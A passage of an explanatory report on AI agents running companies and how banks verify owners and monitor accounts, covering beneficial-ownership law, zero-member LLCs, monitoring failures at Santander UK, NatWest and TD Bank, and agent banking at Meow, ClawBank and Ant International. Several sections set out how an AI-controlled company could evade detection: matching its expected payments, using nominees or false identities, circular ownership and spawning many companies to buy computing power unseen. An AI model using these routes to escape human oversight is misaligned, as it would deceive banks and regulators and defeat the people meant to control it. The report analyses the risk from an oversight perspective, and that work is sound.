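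Knobel also expects that a tax haven might one day give AI agents legal status, which would let an agent form a company without lying. Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company suggests that this could start elsewhere. Knobel says companies without humans may already exist, since few countries have public ownership registers and nobody may be checking, but gives no example.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Knobel defends a version of it in an earlier article, Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025). If a founder writes a program that buys gold whenever the price falls below a set level, the founder still controls the company, because the program only follows instructions. But a modern AI system may act with substantial autonomy, in ways even its developers cannot always predict or explain. Knobel concludes that a founder with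 no technical background who only pays for such a system has no influence over the company's decisions, and so could not reasonably count as its beneficial owner on the basis of control.

An agent's unpredictability does not by itself mean that the founder has lost control. Shareholders often cannot predict or explain what a human chief executive will do, but they still control the company if they can dismiss that person. Likewise, the founder controls the company as long as they can stop or replace the agent. Knobel's conclusion holds if the founder has lost that power, or if, as with the shoe designer, the human never had a connection to the company.

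Knobel accepts that, even then, the law could treat a founder who owns the shares as the beneficial owner, whether or not they control the company. The more general objection is that some human nearly always benefits from a company or can be made liable for it, so the authorities would still have someone to look for.

Knobel argued in the May 2025 article, three months before the more pessimistic one, that as long as people use AI to make money, they will probably try to collect it, so following the money should lead to them. Colombia already includes benefits, such as the right to receive dividends, in its definition of a beneficial owner. Such a test could identify a person who holds no shares in an AI-run company but receives its profits.

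A benefit test would work less well if the agent kept the money to pay for its own computing power. The cloud provider would then receive most of the company's income, but many ordinary businesses also pay most of their income to one supplier, and this does not make the supplier an owner. The test would need to distinguish a person who takes the profits from one who sells to the company at a fair price.

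A government can make whoever signs for a company liable for what it does, giving that person a reason to watch the agent or refuse to sign. Knobel points out in the August article that without such a person there is little to punish, and an AI agent could create hundreds of companies, each of which could lose no more than its own assets. Knobel would therefore require every company to have at least one liable human.

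Authorities can learn little about who makes an AI-controlled company's decisions from the name of a human beneficial owner. The name is still useful if they want someone to question, sue or prosecute, provided the person is real and within reach. Knobel's own remedy relies on this use, so "obsolete" seems too strong for beneficial ownership as a whole.

### Companies with no members

If a company could lawfully have no owner, the reply that there is always an owner to find would fail. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that US law already permits this. In Bayern's scenario, a person forms a limited liability company whose operating agreement commits it to follow the output of a piece of software. The person transfers assets to the company, then withdraws as its only member (the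 legal term for an owner of such a company). The company continues to exist under the software's direction.

The argument depends on what happens after the last member leaves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the founders may change in the operating agreement, like many other rules in the act. On that reading, they could agree in advance that the company will continue without members.

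Some state laws are less favourable to Bayern's argument. Delaware's statute defines a limited liability company as having at least one member. When the last member leaves, the company dissolves unless someone joins within a period set by the statute or the operating agreement. The agreement might lengthen that period, but a court would have to decide whether it could extend it indefinitely.

Legal scholars disagree about whether courts would accept the idea. Matthew Scherer rejected it in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that legislatures did not write these statutes to give AI systems legal personhood and that courts should not read them that way. Lynn LoPucki accepted and extended Bayern's conclusion in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that software could lawfully control most types of legal entity in most countries. LoPucki added that a ban in one state might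 achieve little because a company can easily move to a more permissive jurisdiction. No court appears to have settled the matter.

Even if Scherer is right about companies with no members, a company with members can still have no human owner, because two companies can own each other. In Knobel's example, a man named John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B, and John then transfers his shares in Company A to Company B. Tracing the ownership now leads in a circle and never reaches a person. Knobel thinks that this has been very easy to do for years, and that it usually hides little, because John still signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts. If an AI agent did those things instead, the authorities could not find a person by looking at who runs the companies.

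A US bank would still need a human name in all these cases. Its standard certification form allows a company to write "Not Applicable" in the section for owners, as the company with five equal owners would, but not in the section for the control person. A natural person also has to open the account and certify that the answers are correct. A company with no members might exist lawfully and still be unable to complete the form truthfully.

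The company could try to solve this by appointing a human manager. If the manager can really direct and stop the agent, the declaration is true, but the company is no longer AI-controlled. A manager who has only a title and a salary is a nominee.

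## Expected-activity profiles and monitoring after opening

Banks mostly check a company's identity and ownership when it opens an account. After that, they monitor the account by comparing its payments with the company's expected-activity profile. Monitoring continues for as long as the account exists, so it is the bank's main chance to notice that a company has changed, for example because an AI agent has taken over.

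### How the bank makes the profile

Much of the profile comes from the application form. In 2013, Santander UK asked small businesses what they did, what turnover they expected over the next 12 months and how much they expected to deposit each month, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's penalty decision, *Final Notice* (2022). Staff also recorded the countries where each business operated.

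Banks ask riskier customers for more information. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, suggests collecting financial statements, the expected volume of domestic and international payments, the amount of cash, and details of the company's main customers and suppliers.

The bank then turns the answers into a risk rating. At Santander UK, an employee chose a four-digit industry code from a list, and each code carried a rating of "Standard", "High" or "Refer". "Refer" meant that the bank's anti-money-laundering specialists had to approve the application. The countries on the form were rated in the same way. If every answer was rated "Standard", nobody had to verify that the company did the work it described. The applicant's own description of the business therefore largely determined whether anyone would check it.

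US rules leave more to the bank and do not require it to ask every customer about expected activity, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Requirements* (2020). For a low-risk customer, the type of business and the type of account may be enough to build a profile. The Ohio software company's profile could be just "small software firm, US customers", although many banks would also record the forecast of $40,000 a month.

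The rating also affects how often the bank reviews the customer. In January 2015, Santander UK adopted review intervals of 12 months for high-risk customers, 36 for medium-risk and 60 for low-risk. It then exempted the medium- and low-risk customers in its retail and small-business division, apparently because it lacked the staff and systems to review them. The US has no fixed schedule. The FFIEC manual lists events that may call for a review, including unexplained changes in account activity, a new owner, a change in business operations or a subpoena. An AI agent taking over a company would arguably count as a change in operations, but it could prompt a review only if the bank found out about it.

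### From a payment to a report

At a large bank, software first checks payments against a set of rules, which banks call scenarios, and raises an alert when a payment or series of payments matches one. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation or a suspicious activity report. Employees can also report unusual activity they notice themselves. FFIEC expects banks to assign enough staff to investigate.

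The rules make different kinds of comparison:

- A *fixed threshold* is the same for every customer the rule covers. One rule at TD Bank raised an alert when a personal account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days.
- A *profile rule* compares the account with the customer's own forecast, so a company that expected $40,000 a month might trigger it at $100,000.
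- A *historical rule* looks for departures from past activity. NatWest had one called the "Security Blanket", which drew on the history of every account in the system.
- A *peer-group rule* compares a customer with similar ones, such as other small software firms.

A rule works only if its threshold suits the payments it covers. TD Bank applied its $10,000 rule to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, although Zelle had a daily limit of $2,500 and a 30-day limit of $10,000. Lower thresholds would catch more, but every extra alert takes up an analyst's time. When TD Bank considered extending its rules on cash machine withdrawals to all the countries it regarded as high-risk, it found that monthly alerts would rise by more than 250%. Banks therefore adjust their rules to reduce false alerts, and may lose some true ones as well.

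The analyst mainly asks whether the activity has a reasonable explanation. In the US, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to avoid reporting rules. It must also report a transaction of that size that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, unless it knows of a reasonable explanation. A bank may therefore have to report an unexplained departure from the profile even if it doesn't know where the money came from.

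The decision to close the account is separate from the decision to file a report. Santander UK's investigators could recommend closure after three reports about similar activity over three months or more, and from October 2015 after a single report. According to guidance published by NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, a US bank that files a report does not have to do a separate review to check whether the activity has continued, and can rely on its usual monitoring.

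### Santander UK and the translation service

In May 2013, a company that the FCA calls Customer A opened an account with Santander UK, describing itself as a translation service that expected to deposit £5,000 a month. It was really a money service business that made payments on behalf of its own customers. The bank considered such businesses high-risk and did not want any more of them.

The bank's own file contained reasons for doubt. The public register listed the company under financial intermediation, the company's web address included "FX", a common abbreviation for foreign exchange, and an insurance document described it as a travel agency. The employee who opened the account did not question any of this, and a reviewer marked the application "compliant first time".

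The company made small payments for about five months, as expected. Large sums began to arrive and leave in October. The monitoring software did not use the turnover figure from the application. It raised an alert only in November, when transactions exceeded £1.5 million in a month, or 300 times the forecast deposits.

The alert waited in a backlog until March 2014, by which time about £26 million had passed through the account. The investigator looked up the forecast and the company's website, suspected that the money came from crime, and recommended closing the account. Nobody acted on the recommendation. A second investigation reached the same conclusion in September, after £86 million had passed through.

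In April 2015, Santander UK decided to close the account, but confusion between teams meant it was still open in September, when a law enforcement agency asked the bank to keep it open. The bank then failed to check regularly whether the agency still needed this. About £269 million had passed through the account by the time it closed.

The first failure was in the data, because the bank recorded the wrong business and its software did not use the forecast. Short staffing then added the four-month delay. The worst failure was in the follow-up. The bank had found the mismatch by March 2014, but about £240 million passed through the account after that, some of it while the account was open at the agency's request.

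Santander UK had recorded other customers' businesses wrongly or inconsistently, as well as Customer A's. In 2017 it compared its industry codes for 51,600 business customers with those on the public register, and 38% did not match. Some of these mismatches were probably harmless, since the bank and the register used different lists of codes.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

NatWest first refused Fowler Oldfield, a company that bought and sold gold, then accepted it in November 2011 with a high-risk rating. The company's profile forecast sales of £15 million a year, or £75 million over five years, and stated that the bank would handle no cash. In those five years the company deposited about £365 million, of which about £264 million was cash. Cockerill (2021), the judge who sentenced the bank for breaking the money laundering regulations, gives these figures in *Regina (The Financial Conduct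 Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*.

Many employees noticed the cash. Some of it arrived in bin bags that tore under its weight, and staff at one cash centre were troubled by its musty smell and the number of Scottish notes. Between November 2013 and June 2016, employees filed 11 internal reports and the software raised 10 alerts. The bank did not send the authorities a suspicious activity report about Fowler Oldfield itself until it learned that police were investigating the company. By December 2021, 11 people had pleaded guilty in connection with cash deliveries to the company's premises.

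Some of the failure came from errors in the data. The software misclassified cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheques, and applied weaker rules or none. In December 2013, a bulk re-rating of customers lowered the company's rating from high to low. The bank could not establish exactly why, but someone had changed the company's recorded industry from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores".

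A new office with inexperienced staff and high turnover handled most of the investigations, and many of its analysts cared more about closing alerts within 30 days than about investigating them thoroughly.

The follow-up was worse, because investigators did not look at the forms that described the expected business and relied too heavily on explanations from the company's relationship manager at the bank. The FCA's *Agreed Statement of Facts* adds that two reviews of the account, in November 2013 and March 2016, also missed the large differences between actual and expected activity. Each alert the investigators closed also made later alerts less likely, because the software learned from past decisions.

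### TD Bank and the payments it did not monitor

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, monitoring software covered only about 8% of transaction volume, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as part of its guilty plea. About $18.3 trillion went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The Department of Justice says the bank intentionally left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that US companies use for wages and regular bills.

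FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a bank customer that showed clear warning signs of human trafficking. The customer presented itself as a heating and air-conditioning firm that expected sales of at most $500,000 a year. Between July 2023 and April 2024, more than $3.5 million moved through its accounts, and it paid for hundreds of airline tickets and visa services. The bank had the sales forecast on file but reported the customer only after law enforcement prompted it.

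The main failure was missing data, since software cannot compare a forecast with payments it never receives. The gap resulted from spending decisions. Compliance spending stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while the bank grew, and managers later called developing new rules "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required. The bank was also short of staff and had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. Follow-up was slow, and between 2018 and 2021 customers received more than $5 billion while requests to close their accounts were pending.

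TD reports that in 2025 it introduced a new monitoring platform that covers more scenarios. Regulators publish cases like these because a bank failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often monitoring succeeds. But they show that customers can exceed their forecasts many times over and keep their accounts for months or years. A smaller mismatch would presumably have been harder to notice.

US policy is moving towards less scrutiny of customers that look safe. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), rules that regulators proposed in 2026 would have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers. Under these rules, at least one regulator, the Federal Reserve, would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures.

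### A company that does what it said it would

Suppose an AI agent has taken control of the Ohio company. The company sells the same software to the same clinics, receives about $40,000 a month in card payments and pays the cloud bill. The payments match the profile, so there is no reason for the bank's monitoring software to raise an alert. If an analyst looked anyway, they would find lawful income and payments with an obvious purpose, so even a bank that had fixed every fault at Santander UK, NatWest and TD Bank would find nothing to report.

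The bank sees the amount and time of each payment, who paid whom, and perhaps an invoice number, but not who decided to pay. If a founder pays one invoice and an agent pays the next, the two entries look the same on the statement.

This is also true of spending on computing power, the purchase that most concerns AI safety researchers. A software company whose cloud bill doubles may simply have twice as many customers. The bank can see the provider's name and the size of the bill, but not what the company runs on the rented machines.

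Monitoring is more likely to flag the company if the agent earns its money through fraud, because the rules that catch human fraudsters could catch it too, but the alert would not show that an AI was in charge.

Monitoring is more likely to detect an agent that takes over an existing company, because the bank can compare the new payments with those from when humans ran it. The founders' salaries might stop, or the company might change several suppliers in a week. But human owners often replace their salaries with dividends, and a gradual handover may cause no sudden change. If an agent has run the company since the account opened, the bank has no earlier period for comparison.

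### Signs that might still show

An AI-controlled company might still behave in ways that were once rare among small businesses. The table lists four possible signs of AI control and the kinds of honest companies that could also show them.

| Sign | What the bank might see | Honest companies with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock activity | Payments and logins at all hours, with no quiet nights or weekends | Online shops, and firms that let software or an agent pay their bills |
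| Very fast growth | Turnover that soon passes the forecast | Successful start-ups, including those that use agents instead of hiring staff |
| Many similar companies | Accounts that share devices, addresses or signatories | Company groups, franchises and clients of the same accountant |
| An owner who cannot answer questions | Late, vague or wrong answers about customers and payments | Firms whose owner leaves the finances to a bookkeeper |

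Round-the-clock activity is now weak evidence that an AI agent runs a company. Payment companies sell accounts designed for agents, and a firm that uses one may make payments while its owner sleeps. Fast growth is only slightly stronger evidence. It can trigger banks' existing rules, and the bank may then ask for an explanation, but an honest firm could answer that it automated its sales.

Details shared between accounts are more useful because they can reveal an operation that no single account would show. If an agent created hundreds of companies, as Knobel fears, some of them might log in from the same device or use the same address. Legitimate use of automation alone does not explain why dozens of supposedly unrelated firms would share such details, though a shared accountant might.

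Links between customers help only if the bank acts on them. TD Bank knew from 2021 that five shell companies had the same signatories, but it filed no suspicious activity report on the group until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022. By then the companies had moved nearly $120 million. FinCEN describes another TD Bank customer, supposedly a computer manufacturer, that shared a residential address with several other customers and exchanged millions of dollars with them. Even a bank that acts on such links can miss cases, because it sees mainly its own customers and an agent that runs only one company leaves no links.

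An owner who cannot answer questions about the business is the warning sign that honest automation explains least well. A founder who uses agents but still runs the business should be able to name its largest customers and say why the cloud bill doubled. An absent owner might not know, and a nominee could know even less. If the owner's identity is false, there is no real owner for the bank to call. But banks usually ask only after something else has raised an alert, and the Fowler Oldfield case showed how easily a bank can accept a plausible explanation without checking it against the payments.

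### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alerts if AI-controlled companies are rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody knows how many such companies exist or how well a detector would work.

Suppose banks hold one million business accounts, 100 of which belong to AI-controlled companies, and a detector flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

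| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-controlled companies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other companies | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 alerts (0.8%) are true. If each alert took an analyst an hour, reviewing them all would take about six people working full-time for a year. If the banks closed every flagged account without a review, 9,999 other companies would lose their accounts along with the 80 AI-controlled ones, and the banks would still miss 20 AI-controlled companies.

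For half the alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 12,500 of the other companies, instead of one in 100. Checking the flagged companies a second time would be easier. If the second check were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, it would leave 64 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 39% of the remaining alerts would be true.

In practice the errors would often be related. An honest firm that uses agents heavily might trade all night and grow very fast, so a detector based on trading hours and another based on growth would flag many of the same honest firms. Questioning the owner would probably be a better second check, because an honest firm's founder should be able to answer. The banks would still have to question the owners of about 10,000 companies.

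The detector may also wrongly flag more than the assumed 1% as more honest firms automate their work, which would make it less useful each year. Suppose agents do most of the work at 50,000 of the million companies but humans remain in charge. If the detector flagged half of these companies, that would add about 25,000 false alerts.

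## Neobanks, payment processors and accounts built for AI agents

In the Ohio example, one bank collects the documents, decides on the application and monitors the payments. Many small companies instead open an account with a neobank, which serves customers through an app and has no branches, or start by taking card payments through a payment processor. Neobanks and payment processors divide up the checks differently, and some now invite AI agents to apply.

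### Fintechs and their partner banks

Some neobanks, such as Starling and Monzo in the UK, hold their own banking licences and have the same duties as any other bank. In the United States, many neobanks are fintechs that rely on a partner bank. The fintech builds the app, collects the applicant's details and answers customers' questions. The partner bank must satisfy its regulator that it knows who the customers are, even if its staff never speak to them.

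The bank therefore decides what the fintech has to collect. Synctera, which supplies the technology between fintechs and banks, lists much the same basic information that the Ohio founders would have to provide at an ordinary bank.

A separate firm often runs the identity check. Meow, a San Francisco fintech, uses Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts and verifies identities. Crawford (2026) explains in *Founder Identity Verification*, an article on Meow's website, that the check has to happen in a system the bank controls or has contracted for. Plaid collects the owner's details and documents, and the bank's compliance systems then run their own checks and return a pass or a fail.

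This arrangement divides the evidence among three companies. Plaid sees the owner's face and passport, the bank sees the result of Plaid's check and the payments, and the fintech sees how the applicant uses the app. If software completed most of the application, the fintech would be the most likely to notice, but the legal duty lies with the bank. The bank might never find out unless its agreement with the fintech covers that kind of information.

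A large bank keeps more of the evidence in one place and may ask for more than the law requires. Chase asks a business for its annual sales, its number of employees, the payments it expects to make and details of everyone who owns 10% or more, whereas the federal threshold is 25%. It also asks for the name, home address and date of birth of any employee who will make transactions for the business. Chase would therefore have a record of the bookkeeper, whom the federal rules do not cover, but not of an AI agent that uses the bookkeeper's password.

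### Payment processors

A processor has its own reason to check a business, since it can lose money on it. Suppose a clinic pays the Ohio company by card in January for a year of software, and the company disappears in March. The clinic can ask its card issuer to reverse the payment (a chargeback). If the company cannot repay the money, the processor usually has to.

Straddle, which moves payments directly between bank accounts, says it faces a similar risk. Every payment goes through Straddle's own account at a partner bank. Straddle is therefore a party to the transaction, and takes on legal and financial risk if either side is fraudulent.

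A processor's possible loss grows with a merchant's sales, so it can admit a small merchant quickly on basic details and verify more as sales rise. In the meantime, it can protect itself by delaying payouts or by holding back part of each sale for a fixed period as a reserve. If a processor held back 10% of sales for six months, the Ohio company, with $40,000 a month in card payments, would eventually have $24,000 in reserve.

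Processors also share information about merchants they have dropped for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks. Mastercard runs the main list, called MATCH, and an entry normally stays on it for five years. Each entry covers the business and its principal owners, so a listed owner can't easily start again under a new company name.

These tools address financial loss, which an AI-controlled company need not cause. If it delivers what it sells, its customers have little reason to dispute their payments, the processor eventually releases the reserve, and the company stays off the list. The reserve would still slow the company down at first, because the agent could not spend that money on computing power for six months. If the agent used a nominee and the company were put on the list, the nominee would have trouble accepting card payments for any other business.

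### Starling and Monzo

In 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed financial crime controls at challenger banks, which are newer banks that compete with the established ones. It reported in 2022 that some of these banks did not properly assess how risky their customers were. Starling's problems were serious enough that in September 2021 it agreed to open no new accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls.

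Starling opened its first account in July 2016 and had about 3.6 million customers by 2023. The FCA's *Starling Bank Limited* (2024) concludes that the bank's controls did not keep up with its growth. Between September 2021 and November 2023, Starling opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 high-risk customers despite having agreed not to, according to Fortune's *UK challenger bank Starling hit with 29 million fine* (2024).

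The bank was slow to discover this. In July 2022 it found that a faulty control had let it open more than 290 accounts for customers it had removed over financial crime. It fixed the fault within a day and told the FCA about a month later. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the bank discovered the much larger failure only in March 2023, during an outside consultant's review. By then Starling had also learned that its software had been checking customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. The FCA fined it £28,959,426.

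Monzo had made a similar agreement in August 2020 but signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers over the next 22 months. The FCA fined it £21,091,300 in July 2025, after a 30% discount for settling. The regulator had added £10 million for the repeated breaches before applying the discount, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025).

In the Monzo case, the bank accepted customers who gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own business address, RTÉ reports. LeapRate's *Monzo Fined £21m* explains that the bank did not verify the addresses of most personal account holders, although it said it served only people in the UK. This finding mainly concerns personal accounts, so it is weak evidence about Monzo's checks on companies. But it shows that an automated application can let through an answer that almost any bank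 clerk would have questioned.

Both banks have since worked on their controls, and Monzo has completed a programme of improvements, so these failures may not reflect how they perform now. High-risk customers are also not necessarily criminals. But Starling and Monzo had each promised to turn away a category of customer they had defined themselves, and each accepted tens of thousands of them. Refusing AI-controlled companies would be harder, because a bank would first need a way to recognise them.

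### How an agent opens an account at Meow

In April 2026, Meow launched a service that lets an AI agent apply for a company's bank account and then operate it. A founder instructs an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, which connects to Meow through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to other software. Meow is not a bank. According to its website, Grasshopper Bank provides its banking services.

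Some press coverage made the service sound more independent of people than it is. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) reported that it worked with "no human required to initiate any action". Meow's own instructions include a step for a human. Its chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), in *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, describes the process roughly as follows:

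1. The agent signs up with a business email address. Meow sends a passcode there, which the agent can read because the founder has given it access to the inbox.
2. The agent submits the company's details and information about its beneficial owners.
3. The agent sends the human owner a link to Plaid. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, which should take about five minutes.
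4. Once the checks on the owner and the company clear, Meow gives the agent a digital key to the account, with limited permissions.

By default, the agent can see balances and past transactions and prepare a payment, but a human has to approve the payment before money moves. Meow enforces this limit through the key rather than through instructions to the AI model. If a fake invoice tricked the agent into preparing a transfer, the owner would still have to approve it.

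The owner can remove the approval step. Arvanaghi calls this option full autonomy and says it is only for users who explicitly accept the risks. Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, adds that owners can set daily and per-payment spending limits and turn wire transfers on or off.

The human's part of the process resembles other remote identity checks. Plaid also looks for signs that the Social Security number belongs to an invented person, and checks the home address against postal records. If the selfie repeatedly fails to match, Plaid's staff review the case. A match with a sanctions list stops the application. A founder from abroad may be able to provide only a passport and an address, and the partner bank then decides whether that is enough.

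The agent learns whether the owner passed, but never receives the licence, the selfie or the Social Security number. Meow cites privacy and banking rules as its reasons. The separation also means the owner completes the check on their own device, outside the conversation with the agent. An agent with nobody to send the link to would have to find a person or pass the check with a false identity.

Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), a post by one of Meow's investors, says that the agent is not the legal account holder. The legal position is therefore the same as for the Ohio company. The customer is a company, and its declared owner is a human.

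### Who controls a Meow account

Under the default settings, a Meow agent is a tool controlled by its owner. The owner can refuse any payment and can immediately cut off the agent's access by cancelling its key on Meow's website. How well this control works depends on how carefully the owner reviews payments. Someone who approves fifty payments a day may stop reading them, and the bank would still receive the same approvals.

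Full autonomy makes the arrangement openly more like one with an absent owner. The agent pays suppliers without asking, though the owner can still cancel the key, at least while they can log in.

The application also requires little from the owner, since Meow says the agent can handle everything except the identity check. An owner might therefore never look closely at the description of the business or the expected volume of payments. The bank could later compare the account's activity with a forecast that no human had considered, and an owner who let the agent make up the answers would struggle to explain them to an analyst.

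Meow could know more than an ordinary bank about who is acting. It gives each agent its own key and records agents' and humans' actions in the same log, so the log should distinguish a payment that an agent prepared from one that the owner made. A bank statement cannot do this. Meow also knows which owners have chosen full autonomy, and could probably tell which of them have not logged in for months. That would be better evidence of an absent owner than the payments themselves, but US rules do not specifically require a bank or fintech to look for it.

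### One conversation, a new company

On May 28, 2026, Meow began letting agents form companies as well. Arvanaghi (2026) says in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent can register a limited liability company (LLC), a corporation or a partnership in any US state and open its bank account in the same conversation. Arvanaghi encourages founders to create a separate company for each project and says that "each agent can run its own LLC."

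In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Crawford (2026) describes a trial run. Claude asked what type of company to form, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. After Crawford passed the identity check by phone, Claude filed the papers in Delaware, applied for a tax number and submitted the account application, which the partner bank approved. Claude then issued a card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent a test invoice to a friend of Crawford's. This was a demonstration by the company selling the service, with a real and willing owner, so it doesn't show how the bank would treat a harder case.

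Crawford says the bank's review is straightforward if a company has a "clean" profile. Owners in several countries, past trouble with a bank, or a business that doesn't fit the usual pattern for software or services can each lead to a closer look. A software company with one American owner would presumably avoid all of these, even if that owner planned to leave every decision to an agent.

For the owner's next company, Meow reuses their verified profile, so the agent doesn't ask for another licence or selfie. This makes it easier for one person to own many companies that different agents run, which is close to what Knobel fears.

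Reusing the profile helps the bank by tying all the companies to the same verified person. An analyst who finds something wrong at one company should be able to find the others without having to work out which ones share a device or an address. But reuse also means the owner isn't asked for a new selfie, so an inattentive owner might not notice that the agent is about to open an account for another company.

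### Manfred and the missing name

ClawBank, a small project that builds financial tools for AI agents, made a bolder claim than Meow's. It announced on X on May 1, 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the Ohio registration of a company called Aineko LLC. The names Manfred and Aineko come from *Accelerando*, a science fiction novel by Charlie Stross.

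According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred completed the US tax authority's online form, received an Employer Identification Number within seconds, opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, called the result a "zero-human company". BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, was enthusiastic and wrote that no human had signed the founding documents.

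ClawBank has not publicly said whom it named as the responsible party on the tax form, whose identity the bank checked, or who served as the company's control person. Conder is an obvious candidate, but nobody has published evidence that it was him. The Ohio registration probably would not settle the question, since the state does not require a limited liability company to list its owners when it registers.

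BlockEden.xyz notes that if ClawBank named Conder or another real person on the form, a human was responsible for the company all along, however much of the work Manfred did, and that if it named nobody real, the form was false. The same question applies to the bank's records. BlockEden.xyz also suggests that the company had to report its owners to the government under the Corporate Transparency Act, but by then FinCEN's exemption for companies formed in the United States was more than a year old.

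The order of events is also unclear. Manfred claimed to have a bank account in a manifesto published in April, before ClawBank announced the Ohio company. If that was true, the first account must have belonged to someone else, perhaps a person or another company connected with the project. ClawBank may also have opened a second account once the Ohio company existed.

The claim that Manfred was the first is no better supported. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes Conder, a developer describing the product, as saying that no agent had done this before, to the company's knowledge. Most likely, a human lent a name and passed an identity check while the agent did the paperwork, an arrangement Meow openly offers. Manfred is therefore reasonable evidence that an AI agent can handle the forms, but very weak evidence that one can get through the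 checks without a human.

### Ant International's account

Ant International's account for agents, introduced in September 2026, adds a check on the agent itself. According to PYMNTS, the account verifies the agent's identity, an early form of know-your-agent check, and monitors the agent's actions in real time. The business using the agent can step in.

Ant also promises to cover all of a business's losses if a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. This gives Ant a financial reason to watch for agents that behave strangely, whatever the law requires. But the promise applies when an agent departs from what the business wanted. In an AI-controlled company, there may be no human to say that a payment was a mistake, and Ant would lose nothing if the agent paid for more computing power.

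Agents can use the system to pay one another as little as $0.000001. Such payments would be hard to monitor with the rules described in the last section, which mostly flag large sums or activity unusual for the customer. Thousands of tiny payments an hour might be normal for an agent.

### Which banks let agents in

The largest US banks have moved in the opposite direction. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents operate customers' accounts directly, because of the danger to customers and the bank, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). Citi and Bank of America also restrict agents, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

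| Firm | What an agent may do | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | An outside agent may not operate a customer's account directly | Risk to customers and the bank |
| Citi | A third-party agent may not log in or make transactions, though customers can give some outside services read-only access to their data | Safety of accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Limited access to consumer deposits for now | Unclear who is liable for a payment an AI authorises, and a belief that a human should approve money leaving the account |
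| Meow, with Grasshopper Bank | Apply for an account and prepare payments, or make them alone if the owner agrees | A human owner must pass the identity check |
| Ant International | Use a business account under set permissions | Ant checks and monitors the agent, and the business can step in |

Large banks have money at stake as well as safety. Albu notes that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. This would benefit many customers but cost the banks money. The worry about liability also seems genuine, because a customer whose agent sends money to the wrong place will probably ask the bank for it back.

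Smaller banks have more to gain from new customers than giants such as JPMorgan, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. Meow's partner is one of these smaller banks. In a June article, Arvanaghi also named Cross River Bank as a provider of Meow's banking services.

The large banks' restrictions mostly concern agents that log in to consumers' accounts. They don't amount to a ban on AI-run companies, and they leave open what a company may do with its own software. They also depend on the bank's ability to tell an agent from a customer. In June 2026, two industry leaders told a banking conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

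A founder who wants an agent to run the company's finances has a reason to choose a bank that allows it. If many do, agent-run companies will be concentrated at a few fintechs and partner banks. Those firms would be best placed to see how agents normally behave, and a weakness in their checks would matter far more than one at a bank that turns agents away.

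## Shell companies: how many get accounts and how accounts are closed

The cases at Santander UK, NatWest and TD Bank don't show how often a shell company gets an account, and no authority publishes a count. The question matters beyond AI because shell companies are a standard way to hide money. In *Global Shell Games*, Sharman cites a 2011 study of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

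AI-controlled companies and shell companies pose a similar problem for banks, because the people named on the application may not be the ones making the decisions. Evidence about shell companies is therefore the best available guide to how banks respond when they can't easily see who controls a company. An AI-controlled company isn't necessarily a shell, though, since it may have real products and customers.

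### An experiment with twelve companies

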